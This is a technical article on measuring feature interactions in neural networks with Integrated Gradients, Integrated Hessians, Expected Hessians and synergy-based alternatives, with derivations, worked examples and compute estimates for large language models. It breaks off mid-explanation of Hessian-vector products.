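# Measuring feature interactions by integration in large neural networks: cost, smoothness and numerical approximation

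## Feature interactions and attribution along a path

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, a score for its share in the output. Interaction methods score pairs or larger groups of inputs for the effect they have only in combination. Some of these methods integrate the network's second derivatives along a straight line from a neutral input to the real one. Integrated Hessians is the standard example.

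In most reviews, "bad" lowers a sentiment classifier's output, and "not" often does too, but in "this movie was not bad" they combine to give mild praise. A list with one score per word can show that "not" raised the output here, but not that it did so by reversing "bad". *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) compares two classifiers on this sentence. DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. The scores for pairs of words show that "not" and "bad" interacted positively in the transformer, while the interactions in the convolutional network were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". This is a single sentence chosen to illustrate the method, though the transformer was also more accurate overall (0.91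 against 0.82).

### Features, baselines and interactions

A feature is one unit of input, such as a token (a word or piece of a word), a pixel, or a column of a table. An attribution is a score for how much one feature contributed to the model's output on one input.

Measuring how much an input feature contributed to a network's output requires a point of comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A baseline input, written x′, represents the absence of the cause. They use a black image as the baseline for images, and set every token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the network) to zero for text. They acknowledge that no real text has an all-zero embedding, but defend the choice by arguing that training tends to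 give unimportant words small vectors.

That defence is weaker for current language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that a model trained to predict text from left to right never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. The objection applies less to a model trained to fill in masked tokens, because its mask embedding does represent missing information.

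An interaction is the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. For two features, four outputs are enough to compute it:

$$\Delta_{12} = f(x_1,x_2) - f(x_1,x_2') - f(x_1',x_2) + f(x_1',x_2')$$

Suppose a classifier's output is 0 when neutral stand-ins replace both "not" and "bad", −3 with "bad" alone, −1 with "not" alone and +1 with both. The separate effects add up to −4 and the joint effect is +1, so the interaction is +5. With more than two features, the interaction between two of them also depends on whether the others are set to their baseline values, their real values or something in between, and interaction methods differ in how they set them. A feature's main effect is what remains of its attribution after its interactions are removed.

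### The gradient and the Hessian

Take $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$. Its gradient is the list of its slopes, one per input:

$$\nabla f = (2x_1 + 3x_2,\; 3x_1)$$

At the point (1, 2) the gradient is (8, 3), so raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.08. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, that is, of how each slope changes as each input changes:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

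The 2 on the diagonal is the curvature of $f$ in $x_1$ alone. The 3 off the diagonal is the mixed derivative: each unit added to $x_2$ makes the slope in $x_1$ steeper by 3. (In work on training, "Hessian" usually means second derivatives with respect to a network's weights. Here the derivatives are always with respect to its inputs.)

Mixed derivatives and interactions are two views of one thing. For a smooth function of two features, integrating the mixed derivative over the rectangle between baseline and input gives $\Delta_{12}$ exactly:

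$$\Delta_{12} = \int_{x_1'}^{x_1}\!\int_{x_2'}^{x_2} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial u_1\,\partial u_2}\,du_2\,du_1$$

If $f$ is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, the mixed derivative is zero everywhere and so is the interaction.

### Integrated Gradients

The gradient at the real input is a poor attribution, because a function can change a great deal on the way to that input and be flat at the input itself. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the activation max(0, z). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and the function's only feature gets no credit.

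Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, uses the slopes along the whole route:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt$$

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, with every feature covering the same fraction of its own distance. The integral is the average slope in feature i along this path. Multiplying it by the feature's total change gives the amount of output attributed to that feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ between 0 and 1 to show how the integral captures change that the endpoint gradient misses. The output rises by 0.993 while the gradient at the endpoint is only 0.034, and the integral returns the full 0.993.

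The scores always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness. To prove it, write $g(t) = f(x' + t(x-x'))$ for the output along the path. The chain rule and then the fundamental theorem of calculus give

$$g'(t) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)$$

$$f(x) - f(x') = g(1) - g(0) = \int_0^1 g'(t)\,dt = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

Integrating gradients misses any jump in the output, but kinks such as ReLU's are harmless because the output stays continuous across them. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found this problem in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The router's selection can switch partway along the path, which makes the output jump. Nguyen measured the completeness gap, the difference between the computed sum of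 scores and the output change it should equal. The median gap over 60 questions was 56% of the output change with 20 path points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the selection frozen at its value for the real input, the gap shrank steadily, from 37% at 50 points to 17% at 200.

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, which is the same for any smooth path between the same two endpoints. Different paths divide that sum differently among the features.

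### What single scores leave out

Sarpong and Commey use the product $f = x_1x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), as their running example. The path point is (t, t), the gradient there is also (t, t), and the average of t between 0 and 1 is one half. Each feature therefore gets a score of 1/2, and the two scores add up to the output change of 1, as they should. But neither feature changes the output on its own, since the output is zero at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ gets the same two scores, even though each feature contributes its half independently of the other.

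| Function | Output at (1,0) and (0,1) | Output at (1,1) | Integrated Gradients at (1,1) | Mixed derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −2 |

The last row is a smooth version of exclusive-or, which is on when exactly one of its inputs is on. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on this function and found identical Integrated Gradients scores for "both off" and "both on". In the table's version, the slope along the path to (1, 1) is 1 − 2t, which is positive in the first half and negative in the second. These two strong effects cancel, so the scores are zero, just as they would be if the inputs had no effect.

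Changing the baseline does not help. For the product, a baseline of (1, 0) moves all the credit to $x_2$. This is correct for a comparison with (1, 0), but it still does not show the dependence on $x_1$. Sundararajan and colleagues say in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions.

The mixed derivative separates the three functions, but the Hessian at the input fails as a measure of interaction for the same reason as the plain gradient. In the exclusive-or network, the output was flat around every data point, and Janizek and colleagues note that the Hessian is zero at all of them. Integrated Hessians therefore collects second derivatives along the path by applying Integrated Gradients to its own output.

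### Choosing one number to explain

All of these formulas need a function that returns a single number. For a classifier, the obvious choice is its score for the predicted class. A language model returns a distribution over its vocabulary, so the analyst has to choose which number to use. Common choices are a token's logit (its raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities), its probability or its log-probability. For longer outputs, a common choice is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, uses such a sum for each answer option of a multiple-choice question.

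The pick matters more than one might expect. Nguyen attributed the same generated tokens three times on 120 questions, changing only the score, and compared how the prompt tokens ranked. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The gradients explain why. With $z_v$ for the logit of token v, $p_v$ for its probability and y for the token of interest,

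$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v$$

so a log-probability also credits a feature for pushing down the competing tokens. The gradient of the probability itself is $p_y$ times this. At a single path point the two are proportional, but $p_y$ changes along the path and the averages come apart.

If a model's logits are all linear in the input, no logit contains any interaction, but the log-probabilities still generally have nonzero mixed derivatives because the normalisation over the vocabulary is nonlinear. Part of an interaction score computed on a log-probability therefore comes from the normalisation, and using a logit avoids that part.

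The analyst also has to decide which tokens can receive attribution. When Nguyen counted the model's own earlier output as input, those tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution and the user's question received 25%. To study only the prompt, the analyst can hold the generated tokens at their real values along the whole path, which gives them a score of zero. When Nguyen did this, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed (rank correlation 0.63 with the earlier ranking).

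### From embedding coordinates to tokens

There is no halfway point between two words, so on text the path runs through embeddings. Integrated Gradients then produces a score for every coordinate of every token's vector, often thousands per token. The usual step is to add them up:

$$s_i = \sum_j \mathrm{IG}_{ij}$$

where i is the token and j the coordinate. This only regroups the terms of the completeness sum, so the token scores still add up to the output change. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, do the same with activations at inner layers. For a pair of tokens the sum runs over every coordinate of one combined with every coordinate of the other.

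Some methods, such as *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), instead use the length of each token's gradient vector. This length measures the largest change in output that a small push on the token could produce. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the output, and the lengths do not add up to the output change. The sum is therefore the right choice for splitting an output into main effects and interactions.

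### Differentiating or masking

The methods so far differentiate the model along a path. Masking methods, a second family, replace subsets of the features with neutral values, rerun the model and compare the outputs, much as in the four-output formula for $\Delta_{12}$. They need no derivatives and work on any model that can be run, but $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, so for all but small inputs they have to sample. The two families can disagree even when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight path $x_1$ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to it. Switching the features on one at a time, in both orders, and averaging gives each of them 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

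### Why large networks make this hard

Even a prompt of 100 tokens with 1,000 coordinates each has 100,000 inputs to differentiate, so a full Hessian would have ten billion entries at every path point. Practical methods avoid building it but still need a lot of computation. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a method that uses second derivatives to score single tokens rather than pairs, reports a runtime of 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples at 2,048 tokens. Splitting the text into overlapping windows cut that to 690 seconds, with some loss of quality.

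More computing power does not solve the problem of smoothness. A network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they do not exist. A method that evaluates the network's Hessian will therefore measure no interaction, even if the network computes exclusive-or.

The integral has no closed form for a real network, so in practice one averages the derivatives at a finite number of points along the path. For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Integrals of second derivatives are harder to approximate this way, because a sharp bend in the output produces a step in the gradient but a narrow spike in the second derivative, which widely spaced points can miss.

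## Choosing the interaction score and writing out its integral

An Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of the input. With the baseline fixed, write $\phi_i(x)$ for the score of feature i at input x. If x changes, the score changes too, so one can attribute the score to the features in the same way as the model's output. Janizek and colleagues do this by applying Integrated Gradients a second time:

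$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_j(\phi_i)(x) = (x_j-x_j')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\beta(x-x')\bigr)\,d\beta$$

$\Gamma_{ij}$ is the amount that feature $j$ contributes to the attribution of feature $i$. In "not bad", for example, it is the part of the attribution of "bad" that depends on "not".

### Deriving the double integral

For two different features, differentiating $\phi_i$ with respect to $x_j$ gives

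$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j}(x) = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The factor α comes from the chain rule, because raising $x_j$ by one unit moves the path point at α by only α units. Janizek and colleagues justify moving the derivative inside the integral with the Leibniz integral rule, which requires f to have continuous first and second derivatives. Networks with sigmoid, SoftPlus or GELU activations (GELU is common in transformers) meet this condition, but ReLU networks do not.

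The outer integral evaluates this derivative at the point x′ + β(x − x′). Feature i has covered only a fraction β of its distance there, so the factor in front becomes $\beta(x_i-x_i')$. The path from the baseline to that point runs through x′ + αβ(x − x′). Putting these together gives the pair score:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

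For a feature with itself, $x_i$ also appears in the factor in front of the inner integral, and the product rule adds a term with a first derivative:

$$\Gamma_{ii} = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta \;+\; (x_i-x_i')^2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

with both derivatives again taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′). Janizek and colleagues read this self term as the feature's main effect.

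### Completeness and symmetry

Since $\phi_i$ is zero at the baseline, the completeness of Integrated Gradients applies directly to the second application:

$$\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x') = \phi_i(x), \qquad \sum_i\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}(x) = f(x)-f(x')$$

Each row of the matrix adds up to one feature's attribution, and the whole matrix adds up to the change in output. Janizek and colleagues call the second equation interaction completeness. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, checked the row sums numerically. They fitted a smooth regression model to 500 noisy samples of an eight-feature function that contained products such as $x_5x_6$. They computed the matrix twice, once from the Hessian formulas and once by applying Integrated Gradients to its own output. Both sets of row sums approximately matched the ordinary attributions, and the pairs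 with large scores were those that appeared together in a product in the true function.

The matrix is also symmetric, because continuous mixed derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation, so every pair appears in it twice. Janizek and colleagues report a single entry, while *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) defines the pair score as the sum of the two. Anyone comparing published scores has to check for this factor of two, and a completeness check has to count both entries.

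The scores have three other useful properties. If f is a sum of functions of one feature each, every pair score is zero. If a feature equals its baseline value, its row in the score matrix is all zeros. The scores are also linear in the model, so the matrix for the difference between two logits is the difference between their matrices.

### One integral instead of two

Janizek and colleagues leave the score as a double integral, but α and β enter it only through their product, t = αβ. If α and β are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that their product is at most t is

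$$P(\alpha\beta \le t) = t + \int_t^1 \frac{t}{\alpha}\,d\alpha = t - t\ln t$$

The derivative of this with respect to t is the density of the product, −ln t. The scores then become single integrals along the ordinary path:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1 t\,(-\ln t)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt$$

$$\Gamma_{ii} = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 (-\ln t)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,dt \;+\; (x_i-x_i')^2\int_0^1 t\,(-\ln t)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,dt$$

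The integral therefore needs only one row of path points, not a grid over α and β. The weight t(−ln t) has an area of 1/4. It is zero at both ends of the path and peaks at t = 1/e, about 0.37, so curvature close to the real input contributes little. The first-derivative term has the weight −ln t, which has an area of 1 and grows without limit towards the baseline. That term is a case of path-weighted Integrated Gradients, in which a chosen function of t multiplies the gradient. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes this general form.

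The single integral also makes it easy to see why the rows add up. By the chain rule, summing the second-derivative terms of row i over all j turns them into the derivative of $\partial f/\partial x_i$ along the path. Integration by parts then gives

$$\int_0^1 t\,(-\ln t)\,\frac{d}{dt}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right]dt = \int_0^1 (1+\ln t)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Adding the first-derivative term cancels the logarithm and leaves the plain average gradient of Integrated Gradients. The right-hand side needs no second derivatives, so we can also use it to test code that computes them.

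### A product and an exclusive-or

Take $f = x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so $\Gamma_{12}$ equals the area under the weight, which is 1/4. For the self terms the second derivative is zero, but the gradient at the path point (t, t) is t in each feature, and the integral of t(−ln t) is again 1/4:

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/4 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

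Each row adds up to 1/2 and the whole matrix to 1, as they should. But the matrix assigns half of the output change to main effects, even though neither feature changes the output on its own.

The same split occurs in any function with a constant Hessian H. The output changes by $g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$, where δ = x − x′ and g is the gradient at the baseline. The second-derivative terms of Integrated Hessians add up to only $\tfrac14\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$, and the other $\tfrac14\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$ is in the first-derivative parts of the self terms. The second-derivative terms therefore supply only half the correction that a linear estimate needs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects a linear estimate called attribution patching, which uses one gradient to estimate how replacing an internal activation would change the output.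 Its method adds the full $\tfrac12\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$, in several small steps if the replacement is large. The multi-step version outperformed Integrated Hessians on all nine of the paper's tasks with smaller models, by 1.5% to 13.9%.

Janizek and colleagues use the baseline (0, 0) for their exclusive-or network. When both features are on, each self term is +5.48 and each pair entry is −5.48. Each row sums to zero, which is that feature's Integrated Gradients score, but the separate entries show that each feature raises the output and the interaction brings it back down.

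The Hessian at the input is a score that takes less compute, since it needs only one point, but it is zero wherever the output is flat, as in this network. Flat regions are common in classifiers because their probabilities level off near 0 and 1. Where the output still changes, the Hessian at the input measures the interaction only at that point. If the Hessian is nearly constant along the path, one evaluation is enough, and multiplying the entry for two features by the changes in those features gives their interaction.

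### The four-point difference

The other simple score, the four-point difference $\Delta_{12}$ from the introduction, uses four outputs and no derivatives. For the product it is 1, the entire change in output. It weights the mixed derivative equally over the whole rectangle between baseline and input, while Integrated Hessians uses only the points on the diagonal and can miss an interaction that lies elsewhere. For example, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ equals $x_1$ all along the path from baseline (0, 0) to input (1, 3), so Integrated Hessians gives the pair a score of 0 and $x_1$ a main effect of 1. The four-point difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because neither feature raises the minimum without the other.

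The values chosen for the remaining features can determine the result. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the difference for the first two features is 0 with $x_3$ at its baseline of 0 and 1 with $x_3$ at its real value of 1. Using real values for the remaining features gives each of the three pairs a score of 1, for a total of 3, although the output changes by only 1. ArchDetect, a masking method, divides each difference by the sizes of the two feature changes, squares it, and averages over these two settings. The square, which appears in Janizek and colleagues' formula for ArchDetect, removes the sign, so the result cannot show whether two words reinforce or weaken each other.

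The table compares the scores, with every feature going from 0 to 1. Its Integrated Hessians column adds the two entries for the pair.

| Function | Mixed derivative at the input | Integrated Hessians, features 1 and 2 | Self terms of features 1 and 2 | Four-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1 |
| $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ | −2 | −1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −2 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2^2$ | 2 | 4/9 | 10/9, 4/9 | 1 |
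| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 2/9 | 1/9, 1/9 | 0 or 1, depending on $x_3$ |

### The criticism from synergy functions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the four-point difference to groups of any size. For a group S, they define the synergy function

$$\sigma_S(x) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(x_T)$$

where $x_T$ has the features in T at their real values and all others at the baseline. For one feature this is the effect of switching it on alone. For two it is the four-point difference with everything else at the baseline. With a zero baseline, the function $a + bx_1^2 + c\sin x_2 + dx_1x_2^2$ breaks down into exactly its four terms.

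They prove that no other breakdown over all possible groups meets four conditions:

- The scores add up to the change in output.
- A group that contains a feature without any effect scores zero.
- Adding a function that scores zero for a group leaves the group's score unchanged.
- A group scores zero if its features change nothing while all the others are at the baseline.

The last condition, their "baseline test", implies that a method that scores only single features and pairs should assign a pure interaction of two features entirely to that pair. Integrated Hessians fails this test because it assigns half of $x_1x_2$ to the single features.

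Doubling the pair scores would fix that example but not others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, for a product of powers with exponents $m_1, m_2, \ldots$ and total exponent $M$, Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ the fraction $m_i/M$ of the output change. Applying it twice gives the entry $\Gamma_{ij}$ the fraction $m_im_j/M^2$. Together, $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ receive 1/2 for $x_1x_2$, 4/9 for $x_1x_2^2$, and only about 2% for $x_1^{100}x_2$, although all three functions are pure interactions of the same size at (1, 1). Ranking pairs by these scores can therefore go wrong when the interactions differ in form. If they are all simple products of two features, Integrated Hessians halves each one, which preserves their ranking.

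The factor also appears in a network for comparing images. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) proves that when the network pools its features by averaging, each off-diagonal entry is exactly one quarter of the Shapley-Taylor index, which averages four-point differences over different settings of the other features.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, trace the problem to the second application of Integrated Gradients, which moves feature i along with feature j. In their example, $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, the feature $x_2$ has no effect unless $x_1$ is present, yet its self term is 4/9 of the interaction, as much as the two pair entries combined. They also trained a transformer with 760 parameters to add and subtract integers. Integrated Hessians found the interaction between the minus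 sign and the number after it, but also gave the minus sign a score of its own, which should be zero because the sign's effect depends entirely on the number.

### Alternatives and the case for the original

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two replacements. Augmented Integrated Hessians assigns each single feature and each pair its own synergy directly, and applies Integrated Hessians only to interactions among three or more features. Sum of Powers treats single features and pairs the same way but divides the larger interactions among pairs only. On two features, both methods reduce to the four-point difference. On $x_1x_2x_3$, Augmented Integrated Hessians gives each pair 2/9 and each single feature 1/9, while Sum of Powers gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature 0.

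Baniecki and colleagues keep feature i at its real value and measure how its attribution changes as other features are added. When Integrated Gradients computes the attributions, their scores are a directional version of Sum of Powers. For $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, the scores assign one third of the interaction to the effect of $x_2$ on the attribution of $x_1$, and two thirds to the effect of $x_1$ on the attribution of $x_2$.

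The defence of Integrated Hessians is that Janizek and colleagues define a self term as what remains of a feature's attribution after subtracting its interactions, not as the feature's effect on its own. This definition is consistent because each row, including the self term, sums to the feature's attribution. Comparing their method with the Shapley-Taylor index, they concede that the index does not credit an interaction to smaller groups, but object that it does not connect interactions to attributions. They call the choice between the two properties subjective.

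That objection no longer holds, because Baniecki and colleagues prove that Shapley interactions also add up to Shapley values if each feature takes half of every pairwise interaction it belongs to. They prove the same for Sum of Powers and Integrated Gradients, where the two features may take unequal shares. We can therefore separate interactions cleanly and still recover the attributions.

The remaining advantage of Integrated Hessians is that it takes less compute. All its pairs share one path. For each pair, the augmented version needs four outputs and a separate path along which only those two features change. Sum of Powers needs Integrated Gradients on many masked versions of the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely and recommend choosing a method to suit the purpose.

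Integrated Hessians ranked feature pairs well in a controlled test. Janizek and colleagues generated data with 10 random features and a label made of 20 weighted pair interactions, then trained a network on it. They replaced the interactions with noise, starting with those a method ranked highest, and retrained the network each time. A better ranking makes the error rise faster. Across five kinds of interaction, including products and minima, Integrated Hessians beat the Hessian at the input and ArchDetect and performed about as well as the Shapley-based indices. But each data set contained only one kind of interaction, so the test could not reveal errors in ranking different kinds against each other.

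On a long input, it is therefore sensible to use Integrated Hessians to find candidate pairs, and then compute four-point differences for the few that matter. This takes four runs of the model per pair for each setting of the other features. It will not find pairs that the path misses entirely, as in the minimum example. A self term does not measure what a feature does alone, but two runs are enough to find that out, one with only that feature at its real value and one with every feature at the baseline.

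Pair scores also have a limit that has nothing to do with where the credit for a pure pair goes. The functions $3x_1x_2x_3$ and

$$\tfrac43(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3) - \tfrac13(x_1+x_2+x_3)$$

have the same Integrated Hessians matrix at (1, 1, 1), with 1/3 in every entry, although the second contains no three-way interaction. Distinguishing them takes a third application of Integrated Gradients. Butler and colleagues computed such third-order scores for their eight-feature function and recovered its three-way products. For d features there are d³ of these scores, which rules them out for long inputs.

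### Averaging over many baselines

All of these scores depend on the baseline. For $f = x_1x_2$ and baseline (a, b), the pair entry is $(x_1-a)(x_2-b)/4$, so it vanishes if either feature happens to be at its baseline value. In a table of patient data, no value of age or cholesterol stands for missing information. Janizek and colleagues therefore also define Expected Hessians, which draws the baseline at random from the training data D and averages:

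$$\Gamma^{\mathrm{EH}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha,\beta\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\,\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)\right]$$

The self term gains the averaged first-derivative part in the same way. Each random draw picks both a baseline and a point on the path, so averaging over baselines does not require a full path for each one. Completeness holds for each baseline separately, so the scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. For a network that predicted heart disease from 13 features, Janizek and colleagues used 200 draws and thought fewer would probably have been enough.

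They compared four choices of baseline on synthetic data with products of feature pairs: the minimum of every feature, one random point, an average over random points within the features' ranges, and an average over training examples. Averaging over training examples ranked the interactions best, followed by averaging over random points, and both single baselines did worse. They do not expect averaging to help as much where a natural baseline exists, and for their text examples they used only the embedding of the padding token.

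Averaging also changes what the score measures. For $f = x_1x_2$, with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ as the features' means in the training data, the formula works out to

$$\Gamma^{\mathrm{EH}}_{12} = \tfrac14\bigl[(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(x_1',x_2')\bigr]$$

The covariance comes from the data rather than from the model. If the two features tend to rise together in the training set, the pair gets a positive score even for an input at the average of both. Drawing each feature's baseline value independently removes the covariance but creates combinations of values that may never occur in real data. Scores from different baselines can also have opposite signs and cancel, so a small average indicates a weak interaction only if the spread of the scores is small too.

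## Estimating time and memory before running

The time for a full set of pair scores is roughly a product:

$$T \approx d \times K \times B \times c \times \tau$$

Here d is the number of features, K the number of path points and B the number of baselines. One second-derivative evaluation takes time cτ, where τ is the time for one gradient, which is easy to measure, and c is usually between 2 and 5. The formula assumes that one evaluation gives all the pair scores of one feature, and the method below achieves this.

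The heart-disease network from the previous section has 13 features. With Expected Hessians, the number of draws replaces K × B, so 200 random draws require 2,600 evaluations, which take little time on a network that small. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with 50 path points and one baseline requires 50,000 evaluations, each on a far larger model.

K must include every point at which the code differentiates the network. Janizek and colleagues approximate the double integral over a grid of α and β values, so 16 values of each make 256 points. They found that about 50 points are enough for most problems and fewer than 300 for all, with larger models needing more. Each output also needs its own run, so explaining ten answer tokens separately takes ten times as long as explaining their sum.

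### The full Hessian

Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, represents each token by 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore has 4,096,000 inputs, and its Hessian has the square of that many entries:

$$4{,}096{,}000^2 \approx 1.7\times 10^{13}$$

The matrix entries take up 34 terabytes at two bytes each, which would fill the memory of about 420 GPUs with 80 GB each. The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it would be enough, but 17 terabytes is still impractical.

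Computing the Hessian would also take too long. Ordinary backpropagation needs about one gradient computation per input to build it, according to *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025). Here that means 4.1 million gradient computations at every path point.

Interactions between separate embedding coordinates can be computed when the input is short and the model is small, as Janizek and colleagues did with DistilBERT for their sentiment examples. The model has 768 coordinates per token, so five words give 3,840 inputs and a Hessian of under 15 million entries, which fits on any GPU.

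### One product per token

Scores for pairs of tokens do not require the separate entries. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in token i's embedding between baseline and input, extended with zeros for all the other tokens. Summed over coordinates, the score for tokens i and j is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \int_0^1 t\,(-\ln t)\;\delta_i^{\mathsf T}\, H\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,\delta_j\,dt$$

The code uses the Hessian only in products with vectors, and one product at each path point is enough for a whole row of scores. At each point, the code computes $H\delta_i$, a vector as long as the input. It multiplies each entry by the change in that coordinate and sums the 4,096 results for each token, which gives 1,000 numbers, one for each partner of token i. It then multiplies these numbers by the weight t(−ln t) and the spacing of the path points, and adds them to row i of the score matrix.

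For a small example, give two tokens two coordinates each, and let

$$f = a_1b_1 + 2a_2b_2$$

with a baseline of zero and an input of a = (1, 1), b = (3, 1). The gradient is $(b_1, 2b_2, a_1, 2a_2)$. Moving token a by (1, 1) changes the gradient by (0, 0, 1, 2), and this is $H\delta_a$. Its last two entries, multiplied by token b's change of (3, 1), add up to 3 + 2 = 5. The Hessian is constant here, so the integral multiplies this by 1/4 and the entry for the pair is 5/4. The calculation never needed the 16 entries of the Hessian individually.

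The PyTorch tutorial describes how to build a full matrix of derivatives row by row, using a different unit vector for each row. The token method replaces the 4,096 unit vectors of a token with the single vector $\delta_i$. The result is exact, but the method does not give scores for individual embedding coordinates, which have no obvious meaning. The output is a matrix of a million numbers, which takes up about 4 MB.

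A token's self term also needs the gradient at each path point, which the same calculation already produces. Combining all the tokens' changes into one vector would reduce the work to one product per path point, but that product gives only the sum of each row, not the value for each pair.

### How a Hessian-vector product works

Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to multiply a Hessian by a vector in about the time of a gradient. The method starts from the fact that the Hessian describes how the gradient changes. If the input moves a small distance r in the direction v, then

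$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla f(x+rv)-\nabla f(x)}{r}$$

This already avoids the matrix, since it needs only two gradients. But the two gradients are nearly equal, so rounding errors swamp their difference when r is very small, and the approximation is poor when r is large. Pearlmutter removes the problem by taking the limit:

$$Hv = \frac{d}{dr}\nabla f(x+rv)\Big|_{r=0}$$

The right-hand side is a derivative with respect to a single number. The program that computes the gradient is a sequence of simple steps, and the sum, product and chain rules turn each step into one that computes its derivative along v.

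For the function $x_1^2+3x_1x_2$ from the introduction, the gradient is $(2x_1+3x_2,\; 3x_1)$. Differentiating each component along v gives $(2v_1+3v_2,\; 3v_1)$. For v = (1, 0), this is (2, 3), the first column of the Hessian.

The saving is easier to see in a network with a single unit, $f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where w holds the weights and σ is a smooth activation:

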